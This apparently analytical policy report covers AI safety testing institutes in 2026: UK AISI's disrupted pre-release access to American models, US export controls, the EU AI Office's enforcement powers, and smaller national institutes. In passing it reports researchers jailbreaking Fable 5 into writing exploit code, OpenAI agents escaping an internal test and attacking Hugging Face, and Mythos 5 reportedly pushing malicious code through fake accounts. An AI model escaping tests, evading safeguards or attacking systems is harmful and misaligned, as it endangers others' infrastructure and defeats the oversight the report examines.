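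On 17 November, with the government's reply overdue, senior figures from Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, the Open Rights Group, JUSTICE and other organisations wrote to Prime Minister Burnham. They said AI systems had led to Black people being refused housing and welfare, and that officials used them without proper scrutiny in decisions about people seeking refuge. They asked for a law much like the committee's and for Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it has signed. They suspected the government's silence was part of a general habit of overlooking human rights in its AI policy.

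The government answers, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that existing laws on equality, data protection and human rights apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that AISI adds a deeper understanding of models before their release. In the House of Lords in June, a member of the government that founded the institute praised its work and opposed a single AI regulator. The member preferred that existing regulators apply common principles and weigh them against growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

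This argument has some merit, because a regulator that already knows banking or medicine will often judge an AI system in its field better than a new body could. But people can't easily use their right not to suffer discrimination if they don't know that a machine assessed them, and AISI's work doesn't address that problem. Its staff are mostly experts in areas such as hacking and model safeguards, and they would probably audit welfare systems poorly. It is fairer to criticize the ministers who set up a well-funded body for security risks and nothing comparable for other risks.

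The two camps are also closer than they were in 2023, when the open letter about the Bletchley summit treated extreme risks as a distraction. The human rights committee would prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including any that could escape effective human control. That is a stricter position on superintelligence than the British government's. The two camps still have very unequal access to those in power. Company leaders signed the White House Accord beside the president, while civil society groups were writing to a prime minister whose government had missed its deadline to reply.

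### Proposals for independent evaluators

Several reformers want testers who depend less on both companies and ministers. The problem is partly financial. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and the White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

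The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, came out the day before the accord and addresses this conflict. Under its proposal, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign each one an auditor, so auditing firms could no longer win business by being lenient.

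Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer to have the government supervise private auditors because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases: *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss agency heads. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and political pressure on it could affect every auditor at once. CAISSI's experience in 2026 gives practical grounds for this concern.

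The opt-in fee is the weaker part of the plan. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with company accounts, which outside auditors check under the oversight of an independent board, but American law requires listed companies to have those audits, whereas a developer with something to hide could stay out of the clearinghouse. Their comparison with cars is also imperfect, since American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and the regulator checks a sample. The plan would mostly reach companies that already want to be audited, unless customers, insurers or government buyers made opting out expensive by insisting on an accredited audit.

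Other proposals rely more on the market or on professional standards. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a marketplace that would reward assurance providers for rigour and connect them with developers and other customers. This could bring in more money and people than a government would provide, but buyers often prefer a certificate to an unfavourable finding, so someone would still have to check the quality of the providers' work. AVERI, an institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, promotes independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage and colleagues at 27 other institutions have published eight principles for such audits, including independence, access to information and continuous monitoring. Monitoring matters because a single test before release reveals little about internal use or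 later changes to a model.

None of these plans specifies who must act on a bad audit. Torchbearer Community's objection therefore applies, since even a completely trustworthy warning achieves little unless someone has a duty to respond. The clearinghouse would fit best as the technical side of a system in which a regulator could demand access and order a company to fix a fault or delay a release. Without that regulator, it would still improve on auditors whom the companies choose, mainly because its findings would be harder to dismiss.

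Agencies could take a more modest step against discrimination and similar harms without waiting for a new regulator. Ho and colleagues argue that existing American law on public purchasing and performance measurement already gives agencies the authority to evaluate AI systems throughout their use. An agency buying a system for welfare claims or policing could make such evaluation a condition of purchase and require the supplier to provide the necessary data. This would cover many of the decisions in which the state uses AI on people who cannot choose another provider, but it would not cover private employers or landlords.

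## How Washington delayed British access to new models in 2026

AISI can test a new American model only if the company agrees and the American government doesn't object. For most of AISI's first three years, only the company's agreement seemed to matter. In 2026 Washington interfered twice, through export controls in June and a request to OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

### The June export controls

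On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it for cyber defence. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both before release, according to the Hansard transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

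Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic described the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order in a letter.

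The letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

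Some people suspected another motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to drop limits on military use of its models. The administration called the order a national security measure unrelated to that dispute. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, linked the two on social media, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026).

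Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, sought an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The claim that Britain was refused rests on that one unnamed source. The minister told the Lords on 16 June only that Britain was in touch with the US government, and would not discuss American export decisions.

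In the same debate, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not say what it had found, and preferred to leave regulation to each sector's existing regulators. The British government declined to seek a power similar to the one the American government had just used to force two models off the market over a flaw in their safeguards.

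The stand-off ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

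AISI lost less than most users in June because it had done its main testing before the order. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos only in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

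Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving AISI access first. The Financial Times broke the story, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged the lack of access.

Anthropic has not said why it did this. Its launch announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to admit more "domestic and international partners". This suggests that the company could not decide alone. In July CNBC had reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was choosing who got Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).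 A White House official denied this, telling reporters that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

Whatever kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI did not yet affect OpenAI. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which the company had placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic", but did not address AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1.

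On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request almost certainly happened, since the reports have sources in both governments, but nobody has published its text or date.

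The American official gave two reasons, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official also said the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and described going first as US policy for every new frontier model.

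The security reason has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them, and each additional copy could be stolen. But AISI already handled secret work and had tested earlier Mythos models without any reported leak. British hospitals and banks also run much of the same software as American ones, so they need early warning too. After AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the findings to advise companies and regulators. Chatham House had argued in July that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

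The claim about existing policy is harder to accept. AISI tested the June models before their release, so even if American agencies had always gone first, the policy must have become stricter or officials must have begun to enforce it differently. The administration still hasn't published its testing framework, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a rule about foreign testers.

It is also unclear how far the companies complied. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and its handling of Mythos 5.1 fits that. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as the second Anthropic model that AISI had missed, but neither company confirmed this. There is even less evidence that OpenAI withheld a model, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

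### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment, so the American side of the story also has no named source.

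The evidence from the British side is firmer. Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI was evaluating new models again, though the model he named came from Google, a company the reported request had not mentioned. In late October XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI had compared Mythos 5 with newer models and disagreed with Anthropic about why the newer ones behaved better. AISI also almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to run its Zero Energy test on GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests show that cooperation had resumed, but not how early AISI received each model. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described access as restored.

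The usual figure of 17 days measures the time between the two newspaper reports of the interruption, but the request must have come before Politico's story. If the same policy kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the interruption lasted about 40 days, from 1 September to 11 October. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five new models in the first three weeks of September.

### Two permissions

AISI can test a closed American model before release only if the company shares it and the American government does not object. Britain cannot compel either of them, because it has no law requiring companies to share models and has announced no agreement that obliges the United States to let AISI test them. AISI needs neither permission to test an open-weight model once it is public, so it is now legally easier for AISI to test a Chinese open-weight model than a closed American one.

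AISI has worked hard to get the companies' permission. Good staff, useful findings and discretion make a developer more willing to cooperate, but they probably matter less to a White House official who is worried about American networks and may never see the reports AISI sends to companies.

The companies could lawfully have refused the September request, but after June they had reason to fear the consequences. In June, OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised American agencies more early access and help from its technical staff, but it made no similar promise to Britain in that announcement.

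### How an exclusive review uses up the time

Time for testing before release is limited, so even a short American review can leave other institutes without enough time to test a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a company allows 30 days for outside testing before it releases a model, and three national institutes, one of them American, each need 12 days.

| Arrangement | Last institute finishes | Result |
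|---|---|---|
| All three test in turn | Day 36 | The last is six days late |
| All three test at once | Day 12 | 18 days remain for fixes |
| The American institute has 17 days alone, then the other two test at once | Day 29 | One day remains for fixes |
| The American institute has 17 days alone, then the other two test in turn | Day 41 | The last is 11 days late |

The exclusive American review leaves the other institutes 13 days. That is just enough for a 12-day test, but a company can rarely fix a serious flaw in the one day that remains. The other institutes finish in time only if the American review and their own testing together take no more than 30 days, so with 12-day tests the American review can last at most 18 days.

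Real tests can take longer, because AISI follows up worrying results with manual work that can last weeks. If a full evaluation took 26 days, an exclusive review of more than four days would make it late. The example uses 17 days, the gap between the two newspaper reports, because the government has not said how long its reviews take.

Testing in parallel avoids most of this, and the British and American institutes tested two models jointly in 2024. However, it puts more strain on the company, whose engineers have to support several teams at once, and it gives more people access to a model without safeguards. A longer testing period would also help. According to Chatham House, the June executive order reportedly began with a 90-day period, which officials cut to 30 days after lobbying. All the arrangements in the table would fit within 90 days, with at least seven weeks to spare.

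### A treaty or an alliance

On one reading of the episode, national testing will stay fragile until a treaty protects it. An American official could interrupt AISI's work with a request, without giving public reasons or an end date, and nothing prevents another such request. The June order shows that the problem went beyond one office or one misunderstanding. On this reading, AISI was lucky that the September interruption was short.

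The episode can also be read as an alliance correcting a mistake. The American official had spoken of securing systems before the models were "shared with partners", which implies a delay rather than a permanent ban, and the White House reversed its decision within weeks. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the result "a big win for the UK". By then, the UK was preparing to call for international regulation. A treaty would probably have taken years to negotiate.

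The alliance explanation fits September better than June, when Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and got nothing until Anthropic had satisfied the American government. Even for September, it assumes that British diplomacy changed minds in Washington. That is plausible, since Trump had met Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, on 22 September, but no public evidence shows that they discussed AISI. American agencies may simply have finished their reviews. The administration was also changing its broader approach to AI safety, and two days before the reversal its task force had told developers to report security incidents.

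The view that British access is fragile is therefore the stronger one, but a treaty is not necessarily the remedy. The June order cited national security, and the United States would probably insist on a national security exception in any treaty. A narrower agreement might achieve more. The University of Surrey has published a proposal for governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Britain and the United States could agree, for example, that American agencies may have access first for up to ten days and that AISI then receives the same version of the model.

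The United States could still break such an agreement, but it would have to do so openly, and companies could cite it when they shared a model. The agreement would help Britain more than other countries. The reported reversal concerned only AISI, and most other national institutes have less to offer Washington in return for access.

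## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office does some of the work of an AI safety institute, but it is also a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and models from developers, fine them, and order a model off the market. By December it had used these powers to request a lot of information, but there was no public sign that they had got it a model AISI lacked. AISI has none of these powers, and a law like Europe's looked like the obvious remedy when AISI lost early access to American models in September.

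The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD, some months before the AI Act entered into force. Enforcement is only part of its job. The Commission lists six units, including one for excellence in AI and robotics, so the same office both promotes European AI and polices the companies that sell AI in Europe. The Commission also wants the Office to become "a global reference point", which repeats the ambition to be a hub, this time backed by a law.

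### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The Act sets two levels of duty for providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. The first level requires every provider to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. These duties have applied since August 2025 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*).

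Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the systemic risks, which include biological and chemical incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list is wider than AISI's remit, which excludes bias.

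The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

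which is just over the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model used about 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, so it comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a third of the threshold, although it competed with leading models when it came out in December 2024.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has met the computing threshold, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if its capabilities justify doing so. This option is a sensible answer to cases like DeepSeek's, but it depends on the Commission measuring the model's capabilities first.

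### The code of practice

Article 55 is short, and companies needed to know how to comply with it. Independent experts therefore drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter writes a framework stating which risks it will test for and how much risk it will accept. It also gives the Office a report on each new model around the time of release. If a model is involved in a serious cyberattack, the company should normally send a first report within five days.

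Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies have to comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more frequent and detailed requests for information, so those companies have to do more to prove that they comply.

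The code leaves companies a lot of discretion. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. This would make companies easier to compare, which the Office needs in order to judge dozens of separate reports, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

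### The powers in the text of the Act

Four articles contain the Office's main powers over providers. All took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | None as strict as those for an evaluation |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The documents are insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risk; it consults the member states' AI Board first |
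| 93 | Request compliance or safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For safety measures, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

Although the European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "requests", a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion. *Article 101* does not contain the lower cap of 1 per cent that Christoph gives for refusing information or access, so the maximum fine for refusing to hand over a model is the same as for breaking any other rule for these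 models. The 7 per cent often cited in articles about the Act is the maximum for banned uses of AI.

The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more detailed and goes much further, allowing the Commission to ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can have as much access as the company's own employees, or more. It can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity. Voluntary testers have no such protection when they run a test on the developer's servers.

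The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. The provider may object but doesn't choose the experts. These rules offer a stronger guarantee of independence than the White House Accord does.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. But the Commission needs evidence that the provider has probably broken the Act, so it might not be able to order these measures for a dangerous model from a company that had followed the rules.

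The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to the articles on evaluations and fines. But according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office now also supervises many AI systems that providers build on their own models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and has new investigatory powers to do so. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028.

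### The first four months of enforcement

The Office started quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned safety. Others concerned copyright and were aimed especially at companies that had avoided the Office's voluntary talks or had not published training summaries. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September, but that was probably the day the Commission confirmed them.

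The summer's incidents put the Office under pressure to do more. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face less than two weeks before the powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI did not necessarily break the code, since a company can publish a blog post well before the five-day deadline, but the complaint suggests that the Office had no better source of its own.

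On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is the clearest case so far of legal powers adding something to voluntary cooperation, because a body without such powers can only repeat its request when a company discloses too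 little.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and the Act applies to providers placing models on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. If the Act does not cover companies' internal use of models, European law has much the same gap that British MPs want their own government to close.

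By early December there was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine. Four months is too short to call this a failure. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. X's first fine under that law was €120 million and came in December 2025, more than two years after the company's duties began. But frontier models change much faster than social networks, so a decision that took two years would concern a model nobody used any more.

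### How the EU got Mythos

The Commission had expected its powers to secure access to AI models. In the spring, OpenAI voluntarily offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic had not yet given EU institutions access to Mythos. Regnier said that once its powers took effect, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

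In early June, Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI Office. The American export order interrupted this access days later. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5.1 had been out since 1 September, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that ENISA did not have it.

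AISI, which has no legal powers, had access to Mythos 5 about three months before the EU did, and neither had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. The negotiations with Anthropic ended five weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect. Those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and mentioned no legal demand.

Anthropic and Washington were only partly responsible for the delay. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported in June that the European side still had to arrange secure handling of the model. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model. Even when a law sets a deadline for handing over a model, the regulator needs somewhere secure to keep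 it and staff who know how to work with it.

The think tank CEPS (2026) criticised the EU for spending weeks petitioning a private American laboratory to let it see a threat to the EU's infrastructure. CEPS wanted the Office to be able to evaluate AI models' hacking abilities itself, without relying on developers' statements.

### Staff and technical capacity

The unit that oversees the riskiest models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that this AI safety unit had more than 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the whole Office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Even by her count, the unit is less than half the size of AISI's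 technical staff, and it has to run legal proceedings as well as test models.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has had difficulty recruiting, though its safety unit has attracted some leading researchers. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027, but their funding depends on budgets that the EU has yet to agree. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that would share these posts have 71 people, so they would grow to about 111. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a panel of 60 independent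 experts, described in its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the Office can appoint its members to carry out evaluations. But outside experts are a poor substitute for permanent testers, who can build their own tests and improve them from one model to the next.

### INESIA and the member states

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, such as a bank's credit software, while the Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Yicai reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. The deadline was August 2025. These delays weaken protection for people assessed by AI systems more than they weaken supervision of frontier models.

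France also has a national institute, INESIA, which the government set up in January 2025 as a partnership between existing bodies, with no separate legal identity. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer INESIA. They tasked it with studying risks to national security, testing the performance and reliability of models, and supporting regulators.

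INESIA cannot compel any company, even a French one, to hand over a model. Mistral AI, France's leading developer, answers to the AI Office in Brussels for its duties under the Act. INESIA can offer the Office methods and skilled people, and its staff could in principle serve as outside experts on an evaluation if they met the independence requirements. France also has input through its representative on the AI Board, which the Office must consult before it evaluates a model.

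The division of labour between the Commission and the member states is awkward when testing for the most dangerous capabilities. The Commission has the legal right to access the model, but some tests need secret knowledge that bodies like INESIA's members are more likely to hold, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A member state may hesitate to share secrets with an office that has to show a company its evidence before fining it. The Commission can withhold confidential material from the company, but it then has to prove its case with the remaining evidence. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which would help them share methods more than secrets.

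### Companies that stay away

A developer can avoid the Office's powers by not releasing its model in Europe. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The EU has about 450 million people, so few companies would give up the market permanently. Delaying a European release by a few weeks costs much less, and the Office may have no right to examine the model during that time, even though it is available in the rest of the world.

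The problem is worse for models like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected American organisations. Attackers who obtained such a model could still use it against European hospitals. The Act also gives the Commission no power to make a company supply a model, so the Commission could not have ordered Anthropic to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it switched them off for everyone in June. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) summed up the reaction as a "wake-up call".

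Anyone can test an open-weight model, but no one can recall it once its weights are released. The EU AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, and its exemptions for open models don't cover the duties for models with systemic risk. CEPS argues, citing DeepSeek, that a representative matters little once people are copying the model's files.

The law therefore helps most with documents, incident reports, and closed models already on sale in Europe, and least with early testing, which AISI lost in September. The code's signatories promise the Office a report around the time of release, but neither the code nor the Act gives the Office a routine period for testing before then.

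### American pressure

The American government opposes much of this, and CAISI's mandate includes resisting such regulation abroad. In the autumn, Virkkunen acknowledged that Washington objects to international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports her reply that innovation-friendly regulation builds the trust innovation needs, and that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security.

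There is no public evidence that American pressure has stopped the Office from acting, though its effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary caution and a shortage of staff. If the Commission demanded access to a model under Article 92 while the Commerce Department forbade its export to foreigners, as it did for two models in June, the company could not obey both. Most American developers would probably obey the Commerce Department and contest the Commission's fine in court. The Commission could then keep the model off the European market, but its experts still would not have seen it.

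Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such teams could learn about a model months before its release, and about internal use that product tests don't reveal. Most of those laboratories are in the United States, so the teams would need the cooperation of the US government, whose objections they were meant to get around.

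## Institutes in countries that do not lead in AI development

Few governments have frontier AI developers in their jurisdiction or the bargaining power of a market as large as the EU's, but several without either have still set up AI safety institutes. These institutes mostly test models that foreign companies have already released. They put much of their effort into problems that American and British testers may overlook, such as how a model behaves in Korean or Telugu. Much of this work is useful and needs no special access to the models, but it gives their governments little early warning of dangerous new capabilities, which was a main reason for creating AI safety institutes.

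### Seven countries compared

None of these countries' institutes can compel a company to do anything.

| Country | Founded | Host | Published resources | Legal power | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | None | Research funding, joint tests |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 31 staff, with 60 planned for 2026 | None | Evaluation methods, possible standards |
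| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a government-funded research institute | 8.9 billion won in 2026 | None, though the science ministry can fine companies | Testing Korean and foreign models |
| Singapore | 2024, from a centre opened in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million set-up grant for the centre | None | Tests across languages, testing tools |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | A$29.9 million | None | Monitoring risks, advising regulators |
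| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with universities | About 205 million rupees for the mission's whole safety programme | None | Tools against bias and deepfakes |
| Kenya | None announced by November 2024 | None | None | None | Membership of the Network |

The Canadian budget figure comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), and the Singaporean grant figure comes from CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The Korean and Japanese figures come from 김's ZDNet Korea article *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026), which attributes them to data that the Korean legislator Lee Jeong-heon obtained from his government.

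Japan's institute is growing fastest. According to Lee's data, Japan's budget in this area is more than 80 billion won (about $60 million) after a supplementary budget, nine times South Korea's. Japan eventually wants its institute to have 200 staff, about as many as AISI has now.

Canada's institute mainly funds research. A small office in the ministry handles policy and diplomacy, while outside researchers do most of the science. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that CIFAR, a research organisation, awarded C$2.4 million through the institute's programme in 2025. One project studies fake AI-generated material in the justice system, and another looks at bias against dialects. The National Research Council runs 13 more projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes. The institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about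 their tests, 20 months after its launch.

### Singapore's tests across languages

Singapore made an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. CFG noted in 2024 that Singapore could build on work dating back to 2019 and had already red-teamed a frontier model, meaning that testers had tried to make it produce unwanted outputs. Singapore also produced Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models.

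Its speciality is testing across languages. A safeguard that detects a dangerous request in English may miss it in another language, especially one that was rare in the model's training data. To check this, testers translate a set of prompts, have native speakers correct them, run them on the model and grade the answers. Each step can go wrong. A poor translation may turn a dangerous question into a harmless one, and a second model used as a grader may be unreliable in that language. The work therefore needs native speakers, so it makes sense for countries to share it.

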